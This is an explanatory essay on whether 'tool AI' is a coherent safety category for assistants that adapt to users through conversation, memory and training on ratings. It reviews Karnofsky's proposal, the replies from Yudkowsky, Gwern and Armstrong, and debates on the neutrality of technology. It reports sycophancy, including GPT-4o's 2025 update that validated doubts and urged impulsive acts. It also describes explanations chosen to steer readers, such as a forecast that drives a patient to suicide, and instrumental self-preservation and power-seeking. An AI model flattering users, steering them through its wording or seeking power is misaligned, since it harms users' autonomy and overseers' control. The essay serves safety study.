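# Is Tool AI a Coherent Safety Category for Systems That Adapt to Their Users?

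## Tools, agents and three ways an AI system adapts to its user

Tool AI is artificial intelligence that computes and reports answers or plans and leaves the choice of goals and actions to people. Researchers contrast it with an agent, which is a system whose behaviour some process has selected for its effects on the world, in pursuit of some goal. A program that lists three ways to reach the airport is a tool, while one that books the taxi, pays for it and finds another when the driver cancels is closer to an agent. Both definitions are provisional, because much of the dispute about tool AI is about what "leaves the choice to people" and "selected for its effects" mean in hard cases.

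Some researchers in AI safety, the study of how to keep AI systems from doing serious harm, would like the most capable systems to stay tools. The idea dates back at least to 2012, when Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, proposed Google Maps as a model for advanced AI in a text that members of the forum LessWrong discussed under the title *Holden Karnofsky’s Singularity Institute Objection 2*. A route planner can score roads without representing the driver's mood, but the chat assistants that hundreds of millions of people now use adjust their tone, their emphasis and sometimes their advice to what a person seems to feel and want. It is an open question whether "tool" still describes a distinct and safer kind of system once systems adapt in this way.

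### Why informing might be safer than acting

The case for tools starts with the danger of AI systems that pursue goals. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) locates that danger in combining superhuman skill with agency, the ability to change the world to achieve goals. Bengio and colleagues argue that nobody can yet specify a goal without loopholes, just as legislators cannot write a law without them, and that a capable agent pursuing a slightly wrong goal very hard will exploit the loopholes. Even a well-stated goal may not survive training, since a system can learn a different goal that produces the right behaviour in every test. Almost any goal is also easier to reach for a system that stays switched on and controls more resources, so self-preservation and power-seeking can follow from goals that look harmless. A system that only explains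 and predicts would lack the goals that create these risks. Bengio and colleagues propose a design for such a system, which they call Scientist AI. They appeal to the precautionary principle, under which a severe danger justifies caution even when, as they accept is the case here, its likelihood is unknown.

A simpler argument needs no theory of goals. When a tool produces a bad plan, nothing happens until a person carries it out, and that person can ask again or discard the plan. Agents can act without waiting for that person. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper, Mindermann, Galeev et al., 2026), which has more than 100 contributors, treats the ability to act directly on the surroundings as the important difference between agents and earlier generative AI. It defines AI agents as systems that plan, carry out multi-step tasks and interact with their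 environment, for instance by creating files or delegating to other agents, with little or no human oversight. It also lists non-agentic systems among its research priorities, as safer guardrails for agents.

The pause protects people only if the advice has not changed the standards they judge it by. That is a safe assumption for routes to the airport, but *Affective AI Safety* (Ifländer, Plaza-del-Arco et al., 2026) argues that it fails when a system engages with emotion. According to the paper, emotions help determine both what a person wants and what they notice, so a system that reshapes someone's feelings over months can change both at once. The person may then be unable to register the loss, because they no longer notice the things that would reveal it. The paper compares this with adaptive preferences, the philosophers' term for cases in which people come to endorse whatever their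 circumstances allow.

Ifländer and colleagues define an unsafe system broadly, as any system that represents, infers or optimises over human emotional states, or causally influences them, provided that harm results under normal use. A tool could meet this definition, because it doesn't require the system to have a goal or to do anything outside the conversation. Their account of how people lose touch with their own wants is a conceptual argument, and they do not measure that loss in anyone. Still, if the account describes something real, the human check on a tool's output is weaker than it appears.

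*International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) counts people as autonomous when they can really form their own beliefs, values and goals and act on them, without undue outside influence and with meaningful options. Tool AI is defined as leaving action to people, but this definition doesn't address how people form their beliefs, values and goals. A careful reading of each reply might not catch undue influence on that process either. *Shielded Trajectory Sampling for Personalized Relational Safety in Conversational AI* (2026) argues that the safety of systems that remember personal details and display empathy depends on how the relationship develops over time, not only on the content of individual messages.

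### Language models, human ratings and alignment

Most of these assistants run on a large language model, a program that generates text based on patterns in a very large body of existing text. In pre-training, which takes weeks or months, the model processes billions or trillions of examples, and an algorithm adjusts its weights, the numbers that determine its output, to reduce its errors. The resulting model can continue almost any text, but it does not behave like an assistant until developers train it further in a second stage, called post-training.

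A common method of post-training is reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate or compare the model's answers and an algorithm adjusts the model's weights to make the kinds of answer they preferred more likely. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, describes its process in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). It gives the model a prompt, collects several responses, scores them and updates the model towards the higher-scoring ones. The scores combine several reward signals, including whether an answer is correct, whether it is safe and whether users like it, and the relative importance of these signals shapes the model's behaviour. If people give high marks to agreement, the model will agree more, whether or not agreement is good for them. Researchers call the result sycophancy, which means agreeing with or flattering a user at the expense of accuracy or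 good advice.

After training, the weights don't change until the developer retrains the model. But a finished product contains more than the model. ChatGPT, for example, combines models with a chat interface, filters, web access and other components. Developers also write scaffolds, which are ordinary program code around a model that determines which queries to make and which outputs to release. A change in a product's responses to a user can come from any of these parts.

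"Alignment" usually means the effort to make AI systems behave as people intend, or to give them the goals and values people intend. *'AI Alignment' Encompasses Competing Technical Priorities* (Jha, Svarc and Bagiński, 2026) distinguishes three ideals that the word covers. Task reliability means that a system does what its developers and users want of it. Social judiciousness means that a system, in the setting where people use it, does not create or worsen harmful trends in society. Takeover avoidance means that a system does not optimise for undesirable effects in the real world, the extreme case being a system that escapes human control. A system can meet one of these ideals and fail another. A recommender that maximises clicks may do exactly what its designers wanted, and critics will still call it misaligned with social cohesion or truthfulness.

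Arguments for tool AI grew mostly out of concern about AI takeover. Complaints about assistants that flatter people or make them dependent fall mostly under social judiciousness, where Jha and colleagues also place work on "socioaffective" alignment. So a defender of tool AI and a critic of emotionally responsive assistants can both be right about different dangers while seeming to disagree about whether a system is safe.

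### Three ways of adapting to a user

Suppose a person asks an AI assistant whether to take a job in another city. Anthropic, the company that makes the assistant Claude, studied requests like this in *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026). The study started with a random sample of a million conversations and kept about 639,000 after filtering for unique users. In roughly 6% of those, people sought guidance on what to do in their own lives, and 26% of these guidance conversations were about work and careers.

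Version A of the assistant has only the current conversation to work from. It can perform in-context adaptation, in which a fixed model changes its replies based on what the user has said so far in the conversation. A cook who asks for a curry recipe and then mentions that the guests arrive in twenty minutes will get a quicker recipe. If the person with the job offer writes that their partner hates the idea, the next reply will address the partner's objection. Version A carries nothing over to a new conversation.

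Even this much adaptation can go wrong. Anthropic found sycophantic behaviour in 18% of guidance conversations where people pushed back against Claude's answer, and in 9% where they did not. The gap is only a rough guide to the effect of pushing back, because an automated classifier judged the conversations and people who push back may be asking about more contentious matters.

Version B also stores months of the person's moods and hopes. This adds memory adaptation, in which a fixed model changes its replies because of stored information about the user from earlier conversations. OpenAI's *Dreaming* describes how ChatGPT does this with a background process that goes through past chats and keeps an updated summary of the user. Android Authority's *ChatGPT is getting better at remembering everything about you* (2026) reported the launch of the current version in early June. In one of OpenAI's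 examples, an underwater photographer asks what to buy for automatic flash exposure. Without memory, ChatGPT gives a general checklist, and the photographer has to work out which parts fit together. With memory, it names a trigger that fits the camera housing and one of the flash units the photographer has mentioned before.

In the job offer case, the same mechanism might bring up the person's dread of Monday mornings, an old wish to live by the sea and how lonely they were after their last move. A friend who knew these things would give better advice than a stranger, but would also know which considerations sway this person. Version B has the same information.

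Actual products don't go quite as far as version B. OpenAI states in a help page that it trains ChatGPT not to store sensitive information, such as health details, unless the user explicitly asks. Users can also read and correct a summary of what the system has stored. But according to OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT*, the summary may omit details, and the sources listed under a reply may not show every factor that shaped it.

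Version C has everything version B has, and its developers have also trained it on users' ratings. This is feedback training, which changes the model itself so that users rate it more highly or use it more. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o trained partly on a new reward signal from thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. The updated model validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions, and OpenAI began to withdraw it within days. The company's early assessment was that several changes, including the new signal, had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. The episode therefore does not show what effect the clicks would have had alone.

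If users who already hoped to move clicked thumbs-up more often after hearing encouragement than after hearing that they should wait, training on those clicks would tilt version C towards encouragement for everyone, including people who never rated anything. This would happen without any engineer deciding that more people should move. The person with the job offer would still read the advice and make the decision.

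Each kind of adaptation takes different steps to undo. For version A, closing the conversation is enough. For version B, someone has to clear the memory and the old chats that could refill it. Users can't reverse the effects of version C's training by changing a setting, so the developer has to retrain the model or go back to an earlier one, as OpenAI did.

These kinds of adaptation can also overlap. On personal accounts, OpenAI may use chats and remembered information to improve its models if the user has left the relevant setting on, so material stored for memory can later affect the weights. Training on that material is not necessarily feedback training, which depends on how answers are scored as well as where the data came from. For example, to reduce sycophancy in relationship advice, Anthropic generated artificial conversations from patterns in real ones and had a second copy of Claude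 grade the answers against a written statement of how Claude should behave, so the training drew on users' conversations without using their approval to set the grade.

### What "coherent safety category" could mean

To call tool AI a coherent safety category is to make up to three separate claims.

One requirement is that people can apply the term consistently. Two observers who knew everything about a system should agree on whether it is a tool, and not every system should get the same verdict. Some uses of "tool" fail this second condition because they cover every current AI system. In *AI is not an agent*, Margaryan (2025) disputes the historian Yuval Harari's claim that AI is an agent, arguing that agency requires forethought, intentionality and a capacity for self-reflection that no current machine has. In that sense, an autonomous trading program is as much a tool as a spell-checker.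 This view cannot sort AI systems by risk, though it may be a sound view of what people are and who should be in charge.

The safety sense of "tool" does divide systems, but it leaves hard cases. With version B, it is unclear whether to classify the model alone, which is the same for every user, or the model together with a file on one person's hopes. Version C is hard to classify because of how an agent is defined. Training selected its replies because users responded well to them, and a user's response is an effect on the world. If that counts as selection for effects in pursuit of a goal, a great many ordinary chatbots are agents, and anyone who thinks it doesn't count has to explain why.

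Another claim is that developers can build tool AI. A perpetual motion machine is well defined, but nobody will ever build one. Tool AI might fail in the same way if great capability turned out to bring goals with it, or if a system that started as a tool stopped being one as its makers added the memory and warmth that customers like. Bengio and colleagues think a highly capable non-agentic system is possible, and they offer a research plan with arguments for why it should work.

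The remaining claim is that belonging to the category lowers risk. A category can be clear and have many members without doing that. Whether this one does depends on which risk is in question and what the alternative is. Version C leaves far more under the person's control than an agent that accepts the job offer, gives notice on the flat and hires the movers, but it may be no better for the person's ability to work out what they want. Removing adaptation also has a drawback. Version A cannot exploit months of stored hopes and fears, but if nobody mentions the last move, it also cannot point out that the person has tried this before and was miserable.

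## The original proposal for an AI that shows plans instead of acting on them

Karnofsky's proposal began as a criticism of the Singularity Institute (later the Machine Intelligence Research Institute), a research group that expected advanced AI to pursue goals and wanted to work out in advance how to make those goals safe. *Holden Karnofsky's Singularity Institute Objection 2* records that he had found almost no public argument for why advanced AI would have to pursue goals. One paper that people often referred him to simply defined AI as a system that has goals and acts in the world to reach them.

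### Google Maps and the two instruction sets

Google Maps scores several routes on things like distance and likely traffic, then shows the best one. A driver who dislikes it can change the settings to see another, or ignore the program. Google Maps isn't driven by a utility function, a rule that gives each outcome a number for how desirable it is, though Karnofsky conceded that one can describe the program, or anything else, as if it were maximising one. Nothing in it scores higher when the driver takes the suggested route, so nothing would lead it to trick anyone. Karnofsky thought almost all software worked like this or could easily do so. IBM's Watson answered questions by itself on the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, but it could just as well display its leading candidate answers with a score beside each.

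Karnofsky described the difference between tools and agents with two short sets of instructions. Both start by calculating which action would maximise some parameter P, given a data set D. The tool then summarises the calculation for the user, including the best action's likely effects and the other actions that scored well. The agent instead carries out the best action. If programmers can separate the calculation from the step that follows it, they can replace the agent's last step with the tool's. Neither of the tool's steps is an instruction to make P large in the world, which is why Karnofsky called it a category error to describe such a program as wanting something.

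Karnofsky distinguished his proposed tool, which had no goal, from "oracle AI", a name for systems that only answer questions. Most discussions of oracles imagined either a system with its own goals that people would confine and try to control, or one with a carefully designed goal of answering helpfully.

The idea had taken a more exact form a year earlier, in *Phone conversation, 5/10/11* (Karnofsky and Tallinn, 2011). This was an exchange by phone and email with Jaan Tallinn, a programmer who helped to build Skype and who thought the Singularity Institute's work valuable. Karnofsky wrote out his tool in a few lines of pseudocode, an informal sketch of a program for people to read. In mathematical notation it comes to

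$$a^{*}=\arg\max_{a\in\mathcal{A}}\;U\big(f(a,D)\big),\qquad\text{then }\mathrm{report}(a^{*}).$$

The program turns the user's request into a utility function U. For each action a in a fixed list 𝒜, a prediction function f uses fixed data D to forecast the outcome, and U scores it. The program passes the highest-scoring action, a*, to a report function, which breaks the action into parts and displays what would happen at different times and under different assumptions. Replacing "report" with "execute" would turn the program into an agent.

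Karnofsky thought that only the prediction function would need abilities beyond those of existing people and computers. Tallinn worried about that same function, which he compared to a rug with all the potential problems swept under it. A powerful predictor might, for example, take over more and more hardware to compute its answer. Karnofsky replied that people forecast the results of an action without performing it, and he saw no reason a program couldn't do the same. He still thought the tool would be enormously dangerous, but mainly because a greedy or malicious user could ask it how to take control of the world.

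Tallinn suspected that the proposed system was either an oracle in disguise or a narrow AI that was safe only because it fell well short of people at something important, such as predicting human behaviour. An assistant that adapts to its users is getting better at predicting human behaviour, so it is losing the weakness that Tallinn thought might be keeping the tool safe.

### Four conditions

Karnofsky never set out his assumptions as a list, but the argument needs four of them.

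Critics had pointed out to Karnofsky that a program that goes out and collects data is already acting. He answered that a tool works from a fixed data set, apart perhaps from a few simple ways of fetching more that its programmers have approved beforehand. If more data would help, the tool reports this and people decide whether to collect it.

Planning can be separated from acting, because a program can find the best action without performing any. Karnofsky suspected, without high confidence, that all intelligence works by listing possible actions and scoring them before carrying one out. If so, programmers could always leave out the code that carries out the action.

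The program shows its results by a set procedure and does not optimise the display for its effect on the reader. The 2012 text mostly assumes this. Karnofsky stated it outright in a later comment, where he specified a fixed algorithm, with no utility function, for printing the plan.

The program has no goal that persists from one question to the next. If it did, a misleading answer to one question might help it achieve that goal later.

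The three versions of the job-advice assistant meet these conditions to different degrees.

| Condition | Version A (current conversation only) | Version B (adds stored memories) | Version C (adds training on users' ratings) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed data | Yes, within each reply | Within each reply, though earlier replies helped to shape what is in memory | No, since reactions to old replies become training data |
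| Planning separable from acting | Yes, it only writes text | Yes | Yes |
| Display not optimised for its effect | Depends on post-training | Depends on post-training | No |
| No standing goal | Yes | Yes, unless the memory stores an aim for the system to pursue | Disputed |

All three versions pass the usual test for a tool, because none of them can accept the job. The display condition is harder to meet. Post-training commonly rewards answers that human raters prefer, so even version A may have learned to write in ways that please readers. Those raters don't know the person with the job offer, which weakens the effect but doesn't remove it. Version C fails the condition outright, because its training favours whatever wording won approval from people in the same position.

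The program in Karnofsky's pseudocode scores a list of actions before it reports anything. This separation is less clear in language models, because a chat assistant can write its recommendation and reasons in one stream of text, without any underlying list that someone could compare with the advice.

The last row is marked "disputed" because of Karnofsky's own test, which was whether a single parameter drives the system. In version C, that parameter is users' approval, but it is part of the training process, and the running program may never compute it. Formal definitions of agency differ on whether that is enough to make the system an agent.

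Even Google Maps may not meet all four conditions. In *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, the essayist Gwern points out that drivers change the traffic by following its routes, and that their phones report the new traffic back. Gwern also assumes, without documenting it, that Google constantly runs experiments on users to increase usage. If that is right, the service as a whole tests changes on people and keeps the ones that increase usage, and Gwern calls it a "secret agent". Karnofsky was describing the software that ranks routes, while Gwern included the company that keeps adjusting it. The original example therefore already raised Section 1's problem of whether to classify a model or a whole product.

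### Yudkowsky's reply: explaining is also choosing an action

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Singularity Institute, responded in *Reply to Holden on 'Tool AI'* (2012). He accepted that such a system might be the best approach, but objected that it sounds simple only in English, because a programmer has to turn "show me a plan" into code. Karnofsky's sketch did not explain how the program understands what the user wants, models the world, finds good plans without checking every possible action, or explains those plans to the user.

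The explaining matters most here. Suppose the chess computer Deep Blue advises moving a pawn. A player who wants to know why would get a search tree with billions of sequences of moves. Or suppose a system names a DNA sequence whose protein will cure cancer, and nobody is able to verify that the protein folds as predicted. To be of any use, a report has to leave out nearly everything and put the rest in terms that its reader can follow. Yudkowsky therefore restated the task as modelling the user along with the world, predicting how well the user's beliefs would match reality after each possible explanation, and selecting an explanation on that basis. In the notation above, the report step becomes a calculation of its own:

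$$e^{*}=\arg\max_{e\in\mathcal{E}}\;V\big(g(e,D)\big),\qquad\text{then }\mathrm{show}(e^{*}).$$

Here e ranges over possible explanations, g predicts how the reader will respond to each one, and V scores the response. This has the same form as the agent's instructions, because the program works out which action would score best and then performs it. The action here is showing text to the reader, so the tool contains an agent whose whole environment is the reader.

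What this inner agent does depends on V. If V rewards good outcomes for the user, a false statement can score highest when it leads the user to do something the program rates as good. If V rewards the user's happiness, the highest-scoring explanation may be one that persuades the user to take drugs. The commenter Viliam_Bur had already found a problem with rewarding accuracy, which looks safer.

In the example, which Yudkowsky simplified, a patient asks how to get rid of a disease as cheaply as possible. The system answers that there is no escape, that death will come soon and that this forecast is 99.999% reliable. It has predicted that the patient will despair and commit suicide. The disease is then gone, the treatment cost nothing, and the forecast of an early death came true because the patient read it.

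The failure requires predictions that cover how the reader will react to the answer, a score that counts what happens after that reaction, and a search wide enough to find an answer like this one. It does not require any intent to harm the patient. One participant in the discussion objected that the answer was wrong by the system's own standard, since the system told the patient there was no way to get rid of the disease and then counted the disease as gone. The defence was that the designers might have asked for the cheapest technically correct answer, and a forecast that comes true is technically correct.

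A better objection was that a real tool would separate finding the answer from presenting it. The program would first work out the best treatment, and a separate procedure would then put the result into words without trying to make them come true. Somebody would have to program the fatal behaviour deliberately. The person who made this objection also conceded that the more exactly one describes what makes something a tool, the less confident one can be that most powerful AI systems will fit the description.

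A commenter on *Holden Karnofsky’s Singularity Institute Objection 2* noticed an ambiguity in Karnofsky's prediction function, and whether the separation holds depends on how it is resolved. The function could forecast what happens if people carry out an action, or what happens if the program outputs that action. Only the second reading includes the effect of the report in the calculation, so that the deadly forecast can score higher because it is deadly. Designers of non-agentic systems still have to deal with forecasts that influence what they predict.

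A milder case shows why the ambiguity matters for an assistant with a memory. Version B might predict that the person with the job offer will regret moving, because they were lonely last time. If they read this and move anyway, they may expect to be lonely and make less effort to meet people. If they stay, nobody will find out whether the forecast was right. A system that ignores the effect of its words will not choose them to produce that effect, but they can still produce it.

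### How much the explainer has to know about its reader

In the comments under Yudkowsky's reply, Karnofsky proposed a fixed printing algorithm to keep the second calculation out of the tool. The program would compute a plan, print it in readable form and answer questions such as "What will be its effect on X?", all by fixed procedures that don't maximise anything. People would read the results, adjust the program and run it again until the plan looked safe.

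Yudkowsky thought it was conceivable, but hard, for an AI to show people what its plans would do. Every action has a vast number of consequences, so choosing which ones to list requires knowing what people care about. He imagined two plans for rescuing his grandmother from a burning house, one of which destroys her music collection. A program that didn't know people value music might describe the two plans identically. Karnofsky replied that ordinary software had repeatedly overcome such problems. For example, drivers can understand the route Google Maps recommends by looking at the map, even though its internal calculations would mean nothing to them.

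Yudkowsky's example is a good argument that a tool needs a user model, meaning some representation of what its reader believes, feels or wants. But the tool can use that model only to decide what is relevant to the reader, without choosing its words by the reaction they will get. Version B uses its stored memory this way when it brings up the last move because loneliness bears on the decision. A system could also bring up the move because people with this person's history tend to stay put when reminded of it, and staying put scores well. The two replies might match word for word, and the reader has no way to see how the system produced them.

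The philosopher Stuart Armstrong argued in *Tools versus agents* that checking an AI's summaries of its plans is harder than it sounds, and that summarising well is nearly the whole problem. If a plan consists of thousands of emails, payments and lines of code, people judge it by its summary. They can't train the summariser by picking the best of several summaries, because they don't know what the plan contains. Practice on small problems with known answers would help, though it might not carry over to large ones. And if the designers define a good summary as one that people will later agree was good, a plan that changes those people's minds afterwards will pass that test.

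Armstrong assumed a superintelligent system whose plans could remake the world, and much of his argument is weaker at a smaller scale. A person making a decision about a job, for example, can understand every option. But a version of the checking problem arises even without superintelligence. People usually ask for advice because they can't yet tell good advice from bad, so they judge it by how convincing it sounds.

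### Why a tool might turn into an agent

Suppose that programmers could satisfy all four conditions. Critics doubted that the result would stay that way for long.

Tallinn argued that a short "master" program could turn the tool into an agent by repeatedly querying it and sending its answers straight to the internet. His example was a program that repeatedly queries the tool for which data to send in order to reduce the oxygen in the atmosphere. Karnofsky agreed that such a program was probably easy to write, but he did not expect sensible people to write it before they were confident it was safe.

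Gwern argued that people would choose agents over tools because agents make more money. People who check an automated process soon become its slowest part. If human checks account for half the delay in a trading system, no improvement to the rest can make it more than twice as fast. People may also stop improving the results. In "advanced chess", where humans and programs play as teams, strong players at first chose most of the moves themselves. Later they mostly picked among the program's suggestions, and from about 2007 human mistakes, some as trivial as a slip of the mouse, increasingly decided games. People also seldom want advice for its own sake. A driver, for example, wants directions in order to reach a destination.

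This applies less well to personal advice. Nobody gains from deciding in a microsecond whether to move to another city, and most people would not hand over that decision even to a very good machine. Another of Gwern's cases is closer to personal advice. YouTube changed its recommender from predicting the next video a user would watch to reinforcement learning, which takes account of a recommendation's later effects. According to a talk that Gwern quotes, the lead author called the change the largest improvement from a single launch in two years and said, "We can really lead the users toward a different state". Users still chose every video, so the human stayed in the loop, but commercial pressure had changed how the system chose what to show them.

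Gwern also argues that agents learn better than tools. An agent can always decline to act, so with enough data it should do at least as well as a tool, and it will do better wherever acting helps. One way to act is to choose what data to learn from. An image classifier that has seen 99 dogs and one cat, for example, improves faster if it can choose to train on more images of cats. AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go, first reached professional level by learning to predict moves from human games, then became superhuman by playing against itself. On this view, the fixed data set that Karnofsky wanted for safety also limits how well a tool can learn.

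Armstrong's *Tools want to become agents* (2014) argues that a tool AI's plans could lead to it becoming an agent. When people ask a tool for the best plan to reach a goal with the resources they control, their most capable resource is the AI itself. For almost any goal, the best plan is therefore to turn the AI into an agent that pursues it, and this plan gets better as the AI gets smarter. This step need not be explicit in the plan. It could be a by-product, or the plan could merely lead people to keep consulting the tool and following its advice.

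Commenters objected that one can tell a program to finish a limited task and stop. Armstrong replied that stopping after it has suggested a plan puts no limit on what the plan contains. He also accepted that his was a toy example and that the real question was how far it generalised. Applied to today's assistants, the example is far-fetched, since people would have to carry out the plan and could see roughly what it involved. The variant in which people simply keep coming back is much less far-fetched. It requires no cunning plan from the AI, because a company that wants regular customers will work towards the same result.

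### The case for static prediction

*GPT as an “Intelligence Forklift”* (2023), by the computer scientist Boaz Barak, gives a different account of where a model's abilities come from. A weak person driving a forklift can outlift a champion strongwoman, although the forklift has no aims of its own. Barak suggests that language models can supply intelligence in the same way. They get most of it from learning to continue text in a fixed collection, and a human or artificial agent can then use it for its own purposes.

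Barak added in the comments that training on the largest scale takes trillions of small adjustments, and that developers could never make that many if the model had to act and wait for a reward each time. He estimated that 99.9% of the computing for a chatbot such as GPT-3.5 went into the underlying predictor, with a light "adapter" on top to make it useful. That rough figure is from 2023 and may not hold for newer models that developers also train to carry out long tasks.

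Barak said that people would build agents. One reader replied that a pure predictor is very easy to convert into an agent and that competition pushes people to do it. The reader also expected enough training on prediction to produce agency anyway, especially if the training text included records of what earlier versions of the model had done. The two agreed on most of the facts but disagreed about how much followed from them.

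Barak's point weakens Gwern's learning argument, at least as a reason to think that tools must be stupid, since a system can evidently learn a great deal without acting. Gwern's best example also comes from a game, in which a program can play millions of rounds against itself at no risk to anybody. There is nothing comparable for job advice. To learn by trial and error how to counsel people, an assistant would have to try things on people and see how they reacted, which is version C. A system that gives job advice may therefore lose little knowledge by not acting. It mostly loses one way of learning what users respond to.

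### What today's agents settle

Karnofsky's proposal was also a forecast, since he thought that a tool "ought to be our default picture" of how advanced AI would work. Yudkowsky objected at the time that most software acts without human review, as when a computer reallocates its memory or a car changes its fuel mix.

Within a few years, Karnofsky had moved away from this view. In *Three Key Issues I've Changed My Mind About*, Karnofsky (2016) recalled once thinking that the tool-agent distinction was a likely reason why experts seemed unworried about AI. He had since concluded that they had no strong hidden counterarguments. In a longer account, Open Philanthropy's *Some Key Ways in Which I've Changed My Mind Over the Last Several Years*, he added that reinforcement learning might make effective agents easier and faster to build than effective tools, and that deep learning made it very hard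 to see how a program reached its results. He still thought tools had some potential, but saw a greater risk that they would be infeasible.

*Can we evaluate the "tool versus agent" AGI prediction?* (West, April 2023) asked readers of an online forum to score the forecast, and they disagreed. One thought both camps had been fairly wrong, because the new language models were far more general than the tool camp had expected but hardly agents at all. Daniel Kokotajlo saw agents as the default path. He said he would consider himself very wrong if, five years later, the most advanced systems were still basically autocomplete, unable to take long series of actions without people, and nobody had coordinated to slow the work on agents.

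"Tools by default" was wrong as a prediction about what companies would build. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026) documents 30 highly agentic products in wide use. *Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety* (2026) gives examples of what such products do: ChatGPT's agent mode and Microsoft Copilot can observe a computer's screen and operate its mouse and keyboard, and Claude Code edits files and runs commands.

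Companies seem to build agents mainly for the economic reasons that Gwern gave. The online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book warning about superhuman AI, says in *Aren’t AIs just tools?* that AI companies build agents because users want them and investors are excited about them. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) similarly concludes that AI may not strictly need agency for superhuman performance, but that pressure to reduce human oversight pushes developers towards autonomy. The spread of agents is therefore weak evidence that a highly capable tool is impossible, since companies had little reason to find out whether they could build one.

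It is also unclear what the new products show about the concept. *Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety* describes agents in which a language model decides at each step whether to call an outside program, such as a web search, or reply in text. The system adds the result to what the model reads next, and the cycle repeats. This is close to Tallinn's master program. It could support Karnofsky, since developers can evidently add or remove the ability to act without changing the model, but it could equally support his critics, who said that turning a tool into an agent was trivial and that people would do it.

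Some researchers now try to keep the separation without the fixed data set. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (2026) proposes that a scaffold carry out searches and database lookups under explicit, audited rules, while the predictor inside it stays non-agentic. Others no longer look for a sharp line between agentic and non-agentic systems. *A Different Approach to AI Safety* (2025), the proceedings of the Columbia Convening on AI openness and safety, treats systems as more or less agentic depending, for example, on whether they plan, use outside programs and act on a person's behalf without supervision.

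All these criteria concern how much a system can do beyond the conversation. By that measure, version C is barely an agent. But training on ratings would still favour the explanations users liked best, even if its developers removed web search, file access and every other outside program.

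## Whether technology can be neutral

A system with no power to act can still slant the advice it gives. People usually defend such a system by saying that it is only a tool and that its effects depend on who uses it. Heyndels (2023), in *Technology and Neutrality*, collects statements of this kind. The mathematician Hannah Fry, for instance, pointed out that GPS began as a way to launch nuclear missiles and now helps to deliver pizzas. The underlying view, which philosophers call the neutrality thesis, is that values belong to the use of a technology and not to the technology itself. If this is true, we can fault what people do after talking to a chat assistant, but not how the assistant talks to them.

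### Pitt's defence

Heyndels defines the neutrality thesis as the claim that, necessarily, technological artefacts do not embody moral values. An artefact here is something people make on purpose to do a job, and moral values are things a person can endorse, such as fairness or loyalty. The word "necessarily" makes the thesis very strong, because a single possible artefact that embodied a moral value would refute it. Critics can therefore grant that hammers are neutral and still reject the thesis.

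Many people assume that technology is value-neutral, but few philosophers have argued for it. The main exception is Pitt (2014), in *“Guns Don’t Kill, People Kill”; Values in and/or Around Technologies*. Pitt defines a value as someone's endorsement of a preferred state of affairs, which motivates that person to act. When he looks at roads and bridges, he sees bricks, stones and pavement, and he asks of the values, "do they have colors? How much do they weigh?" Heyndels reconstructs the argument as two premises: an artefact embodies moral values only if somebody could identify them in it by observation, and nobody can.

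Pitt has stronger arguments than the joke about weight for denying that artefacts have values. The same object can serve opposite ends and mean different things to different people, so any value that one observer reads into it looks arbitrary. Even if artefacts did have values, he argues, it would be so hard to tell which ones that the claim would be trivial. On his view, values matter when somebody chooses between options, which a bridge can't do. If a racist planner orders a bridge that keeps some people out, the racism belongs to the planner. Pitt's version of the thesis is therefore consistent with designers having values and with their decisions having consequences. He denies only that the finished object has values as well.

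### Designs that settle a question

The example of the racist planner comes from Winner's 1980 essay *Do Artifacts Have Politics?*, which argued that people can judge machines and structures by the forms of power they embody as well as by their efficiency. His best-known example is a set of low bridges on Long Island. Winner held that the urban planner Robert Moses had them built too low for buses, which kept away poor and Black New Yorkers who had no car. Historians have since disputed the evidence about Moses's motives. Heyndels points out that this dispute hardly matters to the argument, because a possible case is enough to refute a claim about what artefacts can never do.

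Winner argued that a design can settle a political question. Once the bridge stands, no official has to turn anyone away or even discuss who may visit the beach. Such designs don't require bad intentions. Winner also described a mechanical tomato harvester, developed by University of California researchers, that paid off mainly for large growers. Many small growers went out of business, although nobody had plotted against them.

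In *Can technology embody values?*, Kroes and van de Poel (2014) offer a stricter test. An artefact embodies a value if its designed properties can contribute to that value, and can do so because people designed it for that purpose. A sea dike embodies safety because it protects people from floods and engineers designed it to do so. A bread knife can kill but does not embody killing, because nobody designed it for that.

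This test is hard to apply to the tomato harvester, which was not designed to put farms out of business, or to a video recommender that leads people towards ever angrier material when its designers wanted only to keep them watching. A defender of the test can reply that once the designers know about a regular side effect, leaving it in place is also a decision.

Heyndels answers Pitt's challenge to find the values in artefacts by appealing to their functions. A description of a hammer's mass and shape leaves out what the hammer is for, and without knowing that, nobody could call it a bad hammer. Researchers routinely identify functions. Historians establish what a planner intended, and sociologists can find functions that nobody intended, as when a totem pole strengthens a group's identity without its members noticing. Heyndels concludes that an artefact embodies a value if people made it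 for a morally good or bad purpose and mostly use it for that purpose. A clear example is a city bench with spikes to stop homeless people from sleeping on it. Because later use also counts, an artefact's value can change, which would be impossible if only the first designer's intentions mattered.

Pitt could accept all these findings and still call them findings about people. Heyndels nearly agrees, since he says that embodied values derive from what people do or culpably fail to notice, and that people are the proper targets of blame. The dispute is therefore partly about words, but it is also about the practical question of whether anyone may criticise a design before somebody misuses it.

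### The weaker reading

A weaker reading of "value-laden" avoids the question of what objects contain. On this reading, a design is value-laden if it makes some morally important outcome reliably more likely, whether or not anyone intended it. "More likely" needs a comparison, which one can write as

$$P(O\mid d,u)\;>\;P(O\mid d',u).$$

Here O is the outcome, d is the design, d′ is another design that the makers could have chosen, and u is the way people ordinarily use such things. A bread knife makes a stabbing a little more likely than having no knife would, but no more likely than any other knife that cuts bread, so its makers bear little responsibility. A gun without a safety catch makes an accidental shooting more likely than the same gun with one, so its makers bear more.

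Pitt's observation that one object can serve opposite ends doesn't count against this reading, which concerns how often each end comes about. The philosopher David Morrow makes one such argument, discussed in a piece published by the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies (IEET). He holds that technologies are not always neutral, because they change how easy or hard the various options are and so make some mistakes more common. Pitt might reply that a boulder on a road also makes accidents more likely, though nobody thinks boulders embody values. But d differs from the boulder because somebody chose it over d′.

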